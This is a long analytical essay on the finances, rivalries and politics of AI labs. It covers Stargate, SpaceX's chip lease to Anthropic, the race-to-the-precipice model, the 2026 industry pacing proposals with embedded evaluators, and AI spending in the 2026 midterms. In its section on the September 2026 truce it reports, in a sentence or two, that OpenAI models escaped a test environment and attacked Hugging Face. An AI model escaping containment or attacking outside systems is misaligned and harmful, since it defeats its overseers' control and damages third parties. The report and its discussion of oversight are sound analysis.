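| OpenAI (Altman) | Some money, and a promise to use the computers | Operations | Computing power without relying on Microsoft |
| SoftBank (Son) | Money, access to lenders, sites in Ohio and Texas | Finance, with Son as chairman | Income from data centres and a more valuable stake in OpenAI |
| Oracle (Ellison) | Chips, construction deals and staff to run the sites | The equipment at most of the American sites | A contract reportedly worth $300 billion over about five years |
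| MGX (Sheikh Tahnoon) | Money | No announced operating role | A share of the venture, and closer ties with OpenAI |

Son expects superintelligence within a decade, so Stargate looks cheap to him. Ellison doesn't need to share that belief, because Oracle earns money from renting out computers whether or not they produce superintelligence, as long as OpenAI can pay. He owns about 40% of Oracle. When the company disclosed the size of its new contracts in September 2025, its shares rose 36% in a day, which briefly made him the richest person in the world. The shares lost that gain within about three months, as investors began to worry about how much Oracle would have to borrow and how much it depended on one customer.

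Ellison also put $1 billion into Musk's purchase of Twitter, a stake that would have turned into SpaceX stock as Prince Alwaleed's shares did. He was therefore building OpenAI's data centres while holding an interest in the lab that was suing it.

Stargate expanded to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, when G42 agreed to build a one-gigawatt cluster with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and the network equipment maker Cisco. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The partners planned to switch on the first 200 megawatts in 2026. The UAE gets advanced computers in its own territory, and OpenAI gets a data centre that someone else pays for. Amodei said he opposed this kind of project when he distinguished accepting Gulf money from building data centres in the Gulf.

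Construction in the United States has gone more slowly than the announcement implied. The first buildings at the main site, in Abilene, Texas, were running by September 2025, when OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank named five more sites and said their plans totaled nearly seven gigawatts. Abilene's original design accounts for about 1.2 of the ten gigawatts that the partners promised. In late November 2026, The National still described both the Abu Dhabi cluster and the Texas project as work in progress.

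Firm figures for how much Stargate capacity is running in late 2026 are hard to find, partly because the name came to cover many separate contracts. According to press reports, the joint venture had hired no staff a year after its launch. OpenAI dealt directly with Oracle for most of the capacity, and Oracle relied on outside developers to construct the buildings. Finished buildings are the only evidence of what the partners' money has bought, since planned gigawatts and signed contracts show only what they hope for.

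### SpaceX's contract with Anthropic

In February 2026 Elon Musk wrote that Anthropic "hates Western Civilization", and he also called it "evil". In May SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all the computing power of Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre xAI had built for Grok. Musk said he had spent time with Anthropic's senior staff and was "impressed", according to The Standard's *Musk's SpaceX strikes data center deal with Anthropic*.

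Both companies had urgent reasons to sign. Anthropic had planned for about tenfold growth in 2026 but was growing at an 80-fold pace, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. Customers were complaining about outages and usage limits. SpaceX was weeks from going public, and its AI division was losing billions of dollars a year. A large customer gave investors a reason to value SpaceX's data centres even if few people used Grok.

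Colossus 1 may also have been of limited use to Musk. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting the site to its other data centres, because signals between them took too long and the chips did not match. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work in step, so one slow connection delays them all. Answering customers' questions is easier to divide among separate groups of chips, and Anthropic said it would use the extra capacity to raise its subscribers' limits.

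Musk probably rented out some chips that he could have used for his own models, as well as chips he could not use well. By June the contract covered about 325,000 chips across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. The troubled site, Colossus 1, holds roughly 220,000, so about a third of the rented chips came from Colossus 2, where SpaceX was training Grok 5 at the time, according to its prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026).

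The contract then grew far beyond the $1.25 billion a month that the two companies first agreed. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared both companies' filings:

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full delivery | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Total if the contracts run their course | about $44 billion to $46 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
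| When either side may first give notice | after three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Length of notice | 90 days | 90 days |

At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay about $37 billion a year, twice SpaceX's 2025 revenue. Bloomberg identified Anthropic as the customer that already accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

The short notice period protects both companies and lets each threaten to end the deal. SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June that it could easily find other customers for the chips or use them itself. Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term. This is consistent with him wanting Anthropic's money for now and the freedom to take the chips back, but the short term also let SpaceX argue that it did not have to publish the contract.

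By November Musk was talking as though he expected a long relationship with Anthropic. He told an audience in New York that the company would most likely want ten more gigawatts of computing capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. Anthropic has announced no such order. SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts in total at the end of September, so Musk was forecasting demand for capacity that SpaceX would still have to build before renting it out.

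Income is the more likely aim of the deal, because Musk also rents chips to other AI developers. Google agreed in June to rent about 110,000 for $920 million a month, and Reflection AI, an American start-up that builds its own models, signed a smaller contract, according to Heffernan in *SpaceX*. The deal could instead reflect Musk's quarrel with Altman, since a stronger Anthropic takes business from OpenAI. Musk helped to found OpenAI because he feared Google's lead in AI, but eleven years later he was renting out chips that could help Google extend it.

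Abu Dhabi profits from both sides of Anthropic's lease with SpaceX through MGX, which owns part of each company. In October, MGX's directors noted with approval that SpaceX's leasing income was growing faster.

### Investors who would not take sides

In its October 2024 funding round, OpenAI asked investors not to fund five competitors: Anthropic, xAI, the search company Perplexity, the workplace search company Glean and Safe Superintelligence, the lab Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI (Reuters, *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI*, 2024, and later reports). The request had no legal force, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion, asks investors to avoid funding rivals* (2024). It also went against venture firms' growing habit of backing several labs at once, which Mascarenhas, in *More VC Firms Are Investing in AI Rivals*, compares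 to buying an index fund.

Several investors ignored it almost immediately. S&P Global (2024) lists MGX, Nvidia and the fund manager Fidelity among the participants in OpenAI's round, and xAI listed all three as investors that December. MGX was funding Musk's lab less than three months after it first invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI later accepted MGX's money at least four more times.

Altman later disputed that OpenAI had imposed a general ban. He said in Musk's litigation that investors with access to confidential information would lose that access if they took an active stake in a competitor. That is a normal precaution and a much weaker demand than the one reported in the press. Musk's competition claim depends partly on OpenAI having deprived its rivals of funding. The overlap between OpenAI's and xAI's investors counts against that claim, although a list of xAI's investors does not show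 how many others chose not to invest.

The Financial Times has reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made an early personal investment in Anthropic, a direct competitor. Google also owns a large stake in Anthropic, so his interests and his employer's may not conflict much. In 2017 Musk feared that Hassabis would create an AGI dictatorship. Someone with that ambition would have little reason to fund a rival lab, although a small early investment would cost him almost nothing. Hassabis may have wanted careful people to succeed even outside his own company, or he may simply have known the founders and thought the investment would do well.

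### When interests parted

Altman and Son probably agree about AI more than any other two partners here, since both expect it to transform the world soon and both want enormous data centres. This shared view kept OpenAI and SoftBank together, but it did not make either accept a worse deal on Stargate. By July 2025, according to press reports, the companies were disagreeing about basic terms, including where to build, and had cut their target for that year to one small data centre. OpenAI continued with Oracle, which could deliver sooner. SoftBank kept its investment in OpenAI and later got two sites of its own.

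OpenAI and Microsoft loosened their relationship in a similar way, and each began dealing with the other's rivals without ending the partnership. Once OpenAI needed more computing power than Microsoft wanted to build, Microsoft gave up its position as exclusive supplier, and in October 2025 it dropped its right to match other suppliers' offers. OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Three weeks later Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to spending $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud.

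Partners with opposed beliefs have done business as readily as partners who agree. Amodei thinks democracies should control AI, but his company, Anthropic, has taken money from a fund chaired by an unelected ruler's brother. Musk accused Anthropic of hating Western civilisation three months before taking the company on as a tenant. Beliefs seem to matter most when a lab is young and the sums are small, as when Jaan Tallinn funded founders he already trusted. Later, chips, electricity and cash are scarce enough that labs deal with whoever has them.

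Shared interests can also change quickly, and the SpaceX contract is the most exposed to such a change. From January 2027, Musk can begin to take chips back from Anthropic if he wants them for Grok. Doing so would put at risk an annual income larger than everything SpaceX earned in 2025, so it would be much stronger evidence of what he wants than his agreement to rent out the chips.

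## Rivalry between owners, and whether it speeds up the technology

Elon Musk helped start OpenAI because he did not want Google to build AGI by itself. Distrust of an existing owner has led to other labs too. Their founders wanted the technology in better hands, but each new lab gives the others a reason to hurry, which could leave them all less time for testing. Whether that has happened depends on how fast the older labs would have moved without the newer ones.

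### The contest for DeepMind

In 2013 DeepMind had no products, but its software had taught itself to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. Google, Facebook (now Meta) and Musk all wanted to buy the company. Musk already owned shares in it, and later said he had invested mainly to keep an eye on AI. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of him, Musk tried to raise money for the purchase with Luke Nosek, a PayPal co-founder, and spent an hour on a video call telling DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, should not control the future of AI.

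Facebook's offer for DeepMind would have paid the founders more than Google's, according to Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021). But Hassabis came away from a dinner with Mark Zuckerberg thinking that Zuckerberg was no more excited by AI than by virtual reality or 3D printing. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 and accepted two conditions, a ban on military uses of DeepMind's technology and an ethics board to oversee it. These conditions suggest that the founders cared who owned their work, but the conditions did not last. According to press accounts, the board met once, at SpaceX in 2015, with Musk among its members. Google later refused to give DeepMind a more independent legal structure, and in 2025 it dropped its public promise not to build AI weapons.

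Both disappointed bidders backed their own labs. Facebook hired the researcher Yann LeCun to start one in December 2013, and Musk co-founded OpenAI two years later. The rivalry quickly raised pay. Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI "to try to kill it". Musk later wrote, in a 2016 email included in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress."

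### Page and Musk on machine successors

Page and Musk had been friends. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes hearing them argue at a party. Page held that digital life was the natural next step in the universe's development, and that letting digital minds be free would almost certainly turn out well. Musk kept asking how Page could know that such minds would not destroy everything people care about. Page accused him of being a "speciesist", someone who thinks less of a mind because it runs on silicon.

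Isaacson dates an argument between Elon Musk and Larry Page about AI to 2013, while press accounts put a very similar one in 2015, so they may have had it more than once. Nearly everything known about it comes from Musk or people close to him, such as Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, to which Musk gave $10 million.

Page's view starts from the idea that a mind's worth does not depend on what it is made of. Someone can accept this and still object to machines replacing people, because having equal worth would not give machines the right to push people out. A defender of Page could reply that every generation gives way to the next, and that this need not involve force. Evidence about how AI systems behave would not settle the dispute between Page and Musk, because they disagreed about whether a future run by machines would be a loss. This helps explain why Musk wanted a competitor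 to Google rather than better safeguards inside it.

### Anthropic's split from OpenAI

Dario Amodei, who ran research at OpenAI and had led its work on the language model GPT-3, left in December 2020 to found Anthropic with several colleagues. They expected models to keep improving as labs spent more on computing power, and thought safety needed far more work than OpenAI's leaders were giving it. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive, and that it was better to carry out your own with people you trust. He denied leaving over OpenAI's plans to sell its models, which he had helped carry out.

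OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI has never treated Anthropic as such a project, and the two companies now compete for the same customers.

Amodei defends the decision by arguing that a careful lab can pull the others up, in what he calls a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives hiring as an example. He says he asked recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they had turned down, and that after a few such conversations those companies almost always took more interest in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the company in front and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*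 that Anthropic is therefore encouraging the others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards good practice. Since Amodei admits that a lab can set an example from second place, the argument does not justify trying to lead.

### Zuckerberg's offers of 2025

People kept leaving OpenAI to start rivals. Ilya Sutskever left in May 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence, which promised to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, left that September and founded Thinking Machines Lab. In 2025, after Meta's newest models had disappointed, Zuckerberg tried to buy both companies.

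Safe Superintelligence had just raised money at a valuation of $32 billion. CNBC reported that Sutskever refused to sell the company to Zuckerberg, who then recruited its chief executive, Daniel Gross. Murati also refused to sell Thinking Machines. According to Wired, Meta then approached more than a dozen of her roughly 50 employees with packages, most of them worth $200 million to $500 million over four years. The Wall Street Journal reported that one co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, could have earned up to $1.5 billion over at least six years, equal to three-quarters of what Thinking Machines had raised by then. A Meta spokesman called the description inaccurate and ridiculous. Tulloch refused at first but joined Meta in October.

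Neither company's founder would sell to Zuckerberg, but he could still hire the people who made the companies valuable. He also disagreed with the other labs. In an open letter that July, he said Meta wanted to give everyone a "personal superintelligence", whereas others in the industry wanted to use the technology centrally to automate all valuable work. The letter also advertised Meta to potential recruits.

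### The race model

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a mathematical model of such contests in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build a powerful AI first. Each has a capability, which reflects its talent and money, and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. A team's speed is its capability minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster, so a winner with a level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

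Everyone gets a payoff of 0 in a disaster. If there is none, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 minus its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 is just as happy for a rival to win, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the outcome depends on how far the leader is ahead of the team in second place:

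winner's safety = leader's advantage in capability ÷ enmity (but never more than 1)

Suppose lab A has a capability of 0.8, lab B has 0.6, and both have an enmity of 0.5. A's advantage is 0.2, so it chooses a safety level of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 and runs a 60% risk of disaster. It can't safely choose more because of what B would do:

| A's safety | B's payoff if it lets A win | B's best payoff if it overtakes A | What B does |
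|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | just under 0.2 | Lets A win |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | just under 0.3 | Cuts its own safety and wins |

If the enmity were 0.25, A could choose a safety level of 0.8 and the risk would fall to 20%. If the enmity stayed at its original level but a third lab with a capability of 0.7 joined, A's advantage would halve, its safety level would fall to 0.2 and the risk would rise to 80%. No lab in the example is reckless. A would like to be more careful but knows that B would then overtake it.

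The example depends on the capabilities chosen, so it helps to average over many possible races. If each lab's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the model's formula gives these average risks of disaster:

| Labs | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 42% | 67% |
| 3 | 32% | 53% | 75% |
| 5 | 45% | 67% | 83% |

In the model, the race is safer when labs know less about their own and each other's capabilities. With three labs and an enmity of 0.5, the average risk is 53% if everyone knows everyone's capability but 33% if no lab knows even its own. A lab that knows it is slightly behind can see that a small cut in safety would win the race. Without that knowledge, it would be giving up safety for an uncertain gain. Real labs publish test scores for nearly every model, which puts them close to the more dangerous case.

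Risk also falls as capability matters more relative to safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends the model, explains that firms can then reach a given level of safety by giving up a smaller proportion of their score. It studies a promise by developers to give away a large part of any enormous profits, which could lower enmity because losing to a rival who shares the prize is less bad. Anthropic said in October 2026 that it would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. With earlier pledges by founders and employees, about a fifth of its stock would go to public benefit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public*. But sharing money would not have reassured Musk, who feared what Google would do with AGI.

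The model describes a single race with one winner and no customers. Epoch AI found that the lead among real labs changed about every seven weeks. With a leader's advantage that small, the model predicts almost no safety work. Labs do much more than that, partly because customers avoid unreliable products and because courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes. The model is better at predicting whether a change, such as the arrival of another lab, will increase or reduce safety work than at predicting how much safety work labs do.

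*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed continuously. If the danger is low, they race. At intermediate levels, they may either race or hold back together, depending on what each expects of the other. Faster progress in safety research makes holding back more likely. According to a summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make a joint slowdown harder to sustain. The two models differ on the effects of information because they cover different situations. In a single sprint, knowing a rival's position tempts a lab to cut corners, but labs that have agreed to slow down need to check that the others are doing so.

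### The case that rivalry speeds things up

The best evidence that rivalry speeds up the technology is the release of ChatGPT. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but kept it private, which Amodei has said was partly to avoid setting off a race. According to The Atlantic, OpenAI's leaders heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and this was one reason they released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic may therefore have helped to start a race even though it held Claude back. Google had also kept its own chatbot from the public. Its managers reportedly declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and it announced a competitor in February 2023. Anthropic released Claude the next month.

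Rivalry also seems to have shortened testing. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some of its testers were getting only days, and blamed pressure to release new models quickly. That month OpenAI also announced a policy under which it might relax its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which is the same reasoning lab A follows in the worked example.

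The evidence on hiring is more mixed. In the short run, an offer of $200 million creates no new researchers, and it can interrupt the project the recruit leaves. But researchers take ideas with them, so frequent moves probably help slower labs catch up. Very high pay may also draw more people into the field after some years.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested the psychology of rivalry directly by having people play a simplified race. As its title indicates, it links unsafe choices to falling behind. Volunteers playing for small stakes are a poor guide to how a chief executive with lawyers and a board would act, but the result fits the spending of Meta and xAI, which both began their largest efforts when they were behind competitors.

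### The case that it makes little difference

Most of these examples concern when a lab released a model, and a rival can hurry a release without speeding up the research behind it. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before ChatGPT came out. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all current chatbots, in 2017, and Google had more money and computers than any start-up. Google would probably have built much the same systems on its own, though perhaps more slowly.

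Rivals also draw on the same supply of chips. When Nvidia can sell every advanced chip it makes, a new lab that buys 10,000 of them leaves 10,000 fewer for the others, and the industry's total computing power stays the same until factories expand. The new lab can still change how the industry uses its chips. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a 2026 study that found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it from safety towards speed.

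Rivalry between owners may do little to speed up AI if other investors would have supplied the same money. Jaan Tallinn believes that Anthropic could have raised its early funding without him. Investors were harder to replace before ChatGPT. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* notes that Intel turned down 15% of OpenAI for $1 billion in 2017 because it didn't expect AI to pay off soon. Musk's money and his fear of Google therefore probably mattered more in 2015 than any single investor's feelings do now.

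*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* attributes the pressure to race to impatience for the benefits, the contest for the prize, and the fact that each lab bears only part of the harm from a disaster. An owner without competitors would still be impatient, and so would still have reason to hurry.

Many founders would also accept some extra speed to prevent a monopoly. If Google had faced no serious competition, it might have tested its systems for longer, but Page and his successors would have decided alone what to do with them. The race model leaves this out, because it counts only disasters and treats distrust of rivals as a fixed number. If that distrust is justified, an additional lab raises the chance of an accident but lowers the chance that one bad owner ends up in charge. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that people overestimate what they gain by racing and forget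 that it makes their opponents more likely to race. It is about competition between countries, but the objection fits OpenAI's history well. Musk wanted OpenAI to be a counterweight to one lab, and he now competes with several labs that grew out of it.

### What data would separate the two

Testing time is the easiest thing to measure. If labs published the dates when they finished training and testing each model, outsiders could see whether testing became shorter in the weeks after a rival's launch. Comparing these testing times with those for launches planned long in advance would help rule out coincidence.

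Chip orders would show whether a new lab increases total spending or only splits it among more labs. Records of early funding rounds would show how many investors had made firm offers, which would help show whether the founders could have raised the money elsewhere. Most of these records are private, though lawsuits and prospectuses have made some public.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 for perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. They show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and then a large improvement. Most of OpenAI's progress between those two models came from further training after the basic model was complete. If the other labs published the same figures over time, outsiders could check whether each lab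 began to train much better basic models soon after a competitor had. Labs divide text into pieces differently, which makes their scores hard to compare, so changes within one lab would be more informative than rankings.

### The partial truce of September 2026

In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to help the world "pace" development. A policy adviser who had talked to many of them told Fortune (2026) that they did not want a pause but wanted the option of slowing down. The letter followed an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

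On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry had to improve its models more slowly. He cited the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing role in building its successors. According to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026), Amodei had seen little sense in similar proposals in 2023, when models were too weak to do much harm or to teach researchers much about what could go wrong.

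He proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work permanently inside each lab, with the same kind of access as employees. Labs in democratic countries would then agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Finally, those governments would seek an agreement with China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the leaders of three rival labs responded to Amodei within nine hours. Altman agreed with him and was the only one of the three to make a specific commitment, promising that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and reposted an interview in which he had suggested that competitors test one another's models before release, but he promised nothing. Hassabis called the direction correct, said that the details needed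 working through, and linked the idea to his own plan for an industry standards body.

By early December the results were uneven. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January to improve security and the new model's behaviour. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), it had also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Any new model that advanced the frontier could not be used to help build the next one for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wanted Congress to require every lab to wait 60 to 90 days.

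OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed them but judged that they fell short of the employee-like access that Altman had promised. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests AI systems for deception and wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. OpenAI also released new versions of its two main models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, that month.

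Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The race model predicts roughly this when one lab holds back and its rivals do not, but Google had probably planned the launches before September, so they are weak evidence of how it reacted to Anthropic. Progress in general had not visibly slowed. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the skills useful for AI research were still advancing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Their organisation, METR, tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks, and OpenAI chose it as one of its four assessors.

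### Sacks's charge and the reply

David Sacks, a venture investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, had accused Anthropic since at least 2025 of scaring people into regulation that would help it. He answered Amodei and Altman with "go ahead" in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had such a large lead that they could slow the frontier by slowing themselves, without a new regulator or an exemption from competition law that would let them "form a cartel". He added that caution was good business because customers want predictable models and a serious cyberattack could expose the companies to enormous claims for damages. If they did nothing until the government acted, he said, it would show that they were trying to write rules that kept competitors out.

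*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, describes how strict rules could protect Anthropic and OpenAI from competition. Large companies can afford tests, auditors and lawyers that would ruin a start-up, and the rules could also hold back freely available models, which may become the two companies' strongest competition. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, has a similar worry from the opposite political direction. He favours regulation and is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but thinks that a company winning the race and about to sell shares should not decide how fast the race goes.

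Amodei replied that a lab can slow down only a little on its own. In his November essay, according to Freedom Bunker, he wrote that the gap between American labs is usually a few months at most, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A longer pause would therefore hand the lead to someone who had not agreed to stop. Legislation would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate. Altman, by contrast, partly conceded Sacks's point. He wrote that OpenAI wanted a federal framework but did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.

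Anthropic's six-week delay is the best answer to Sacks so far, because the company did what he had dared it to do and gave up time that its rivals could use. But the delay is weaker evidence than it looks, because outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic was ready to start in November. Six weeks is also within the lead that Amodei says a leading lab may have, so the delay doesn't show what Anthropic would do if a longer one meant falling behind.

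The delay also cannot show whether the law Amodei wants would protect incumbents, because that depends on whom the law covers. His proposals concern frontier developers, so most start-ups would face no new duties at first, but a company would take them on just as it became a serious rival to Anthropic. The size of that barrier would depend on the threshold Congress chose and on who advised lawmakers.

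## Influence over governments and public opinion

David Sacks's charge that Anthropic and OpenAI want to write the rules for their own industry assumes that a lab's owners can get the rules they want. Some owners already had political influence. Eric Schmidt chaired a US government commission on AI and national security that published its final report in March 2021, two months before Anthropic's first funding round. Peter Thiel spent about $15 million in 2022 to help JD Vance, a former employee who is now vice-president, win a Senate seat. Thiel didn't need a stake in a lab to do this, so a stake matters politically only if it gives its holder something that a donation could not.

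### Money in the 2026 midterms

A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI before the congressional elections of November 2026. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million. The network said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee reported only $50.3 million to the Federal Election Commission (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). The rest presumably consisted of pledges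 or went to affiliates, one of which is a non-profit that does not have to name its donors.

Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future and wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit, Public First Action, on condition that the group not spend the money on elections. Press reports put one of these gifts at $20 million. The condition restricts Anthropic less than it appears to, because a non-profit can still lobby and advertise about AI, and donors who would have paid for that work can give to the super PACs instead.

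Meta runs its own political committees. According to press reports, it set aside about $65 million for state elections in 2026 to support candidates of both parties who favour the AI industry. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, so he can pursue political aims with other shareholders' money as well as his own. Anthropic's founders can do the same through company donations. Even a large stake does not give a passive investor this power.

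The individual donors gave very different amounts:

| Donor | Connection to a lab | Giving for the 2026 elections | Main recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Controls SpaceX, which owns xAI | $486 million to $515 million | Republicans, above all in Texas |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Their firm has invested in OpenAI and xAI | $116 million | Republicans and Leading the Future |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | He co-founded OpenAI | $50 million | Republicans and Leading the Future |
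| Reid Hoffman | Early donor to OpenAI | $41.8 million | Democrats |
| Dario Amodei | Co-founded Anthropic | at least $1 million | Public First |

*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) gives the totals for Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans, and *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026) gives Hoffman's. The Brockmans gave the other half of their $50 million to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC, according to press reports.

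Estimates of Musk's giving differ because reporters counted different things. Mesa's figure of $445.6 million stops at 14 October. El Cronista's *Elon Musk spent $474 million to keep Congress Republican* (2026) includes state political groups but relies on federal records that end on the same date. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026) uses filings from December. Porter's *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk’s Election Failure Revealed* (2026) gives $515 million but also mentions a $20 million refund from Musk's own super PAC after the election. Even the largest estimate is a small share of his wealth. His 40% of SpaceX was worth about $700 billion at the listing price, so $515 million is roughly 0.07% of that holding, equivalent to about $145 for someone worth $200,000.

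### What the money achieved

Democrats won both houses of Congress. Musk spent at least $215 million supporting Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, who received just under 43% of the vote. Of the 40 candidates Musk backed with at least $100,000, two won, according to Hindustan Times. El Cronista's wider count covered 106 candidates who had help from any group he funded, and at least 19 of them had won by the morning after the election, with more than 40 races undecided.

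Musk's spending also became a campaign issue for his opponents. James Talarico, who beat Paxton, told voters that the seat "doesn't belong to Elon Musk". Hoffman spent $16.5 million to help Talarico, so two of OpenAI's first backers funded opposite sides of the race. Musk said afterwards that he felt "pretty foolish" about spending so much, and congressional Democrats have promised to investigate his companies.

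Most of the candidates backed by the two AI networks won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. But Leading the Future gave heavily to candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway. Sledge's analysis of federal records a week before the election found that the networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. In conservative South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

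Both networks spent more on a Democratic primary in New York than on any other contest. It took about two-fifths of their total spending on primaries. One candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore defeated an opponent without gaining an obvious ally, and it lost support over the race. Brockman cancelled a further $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, and the investor Ron Conway said he would not give again. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

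These results fit earlier research. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) pooled 49 field experiments, and its best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in a general election. Most voters follow their party, so persuasion has more chance in a primary, where all the candidates belong to the same party. This gave the networks good reason to concentrate on primaries. The Bores race does not prove that Leading the Future's money worked, because the side that spent almost twice as much lost.

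Donors can also benefit from spending that does not change an election result. A lawmaker who has seen $8 million spent against a colleague may avoid the subject of AI, and one who has received help may take the donor's calls. Blocking a law is easier than passing one, because a bill must pass both houses and survive any presidential veto, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. But politicians who receive help can still change their minds. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertising for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

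### Posts and invitations

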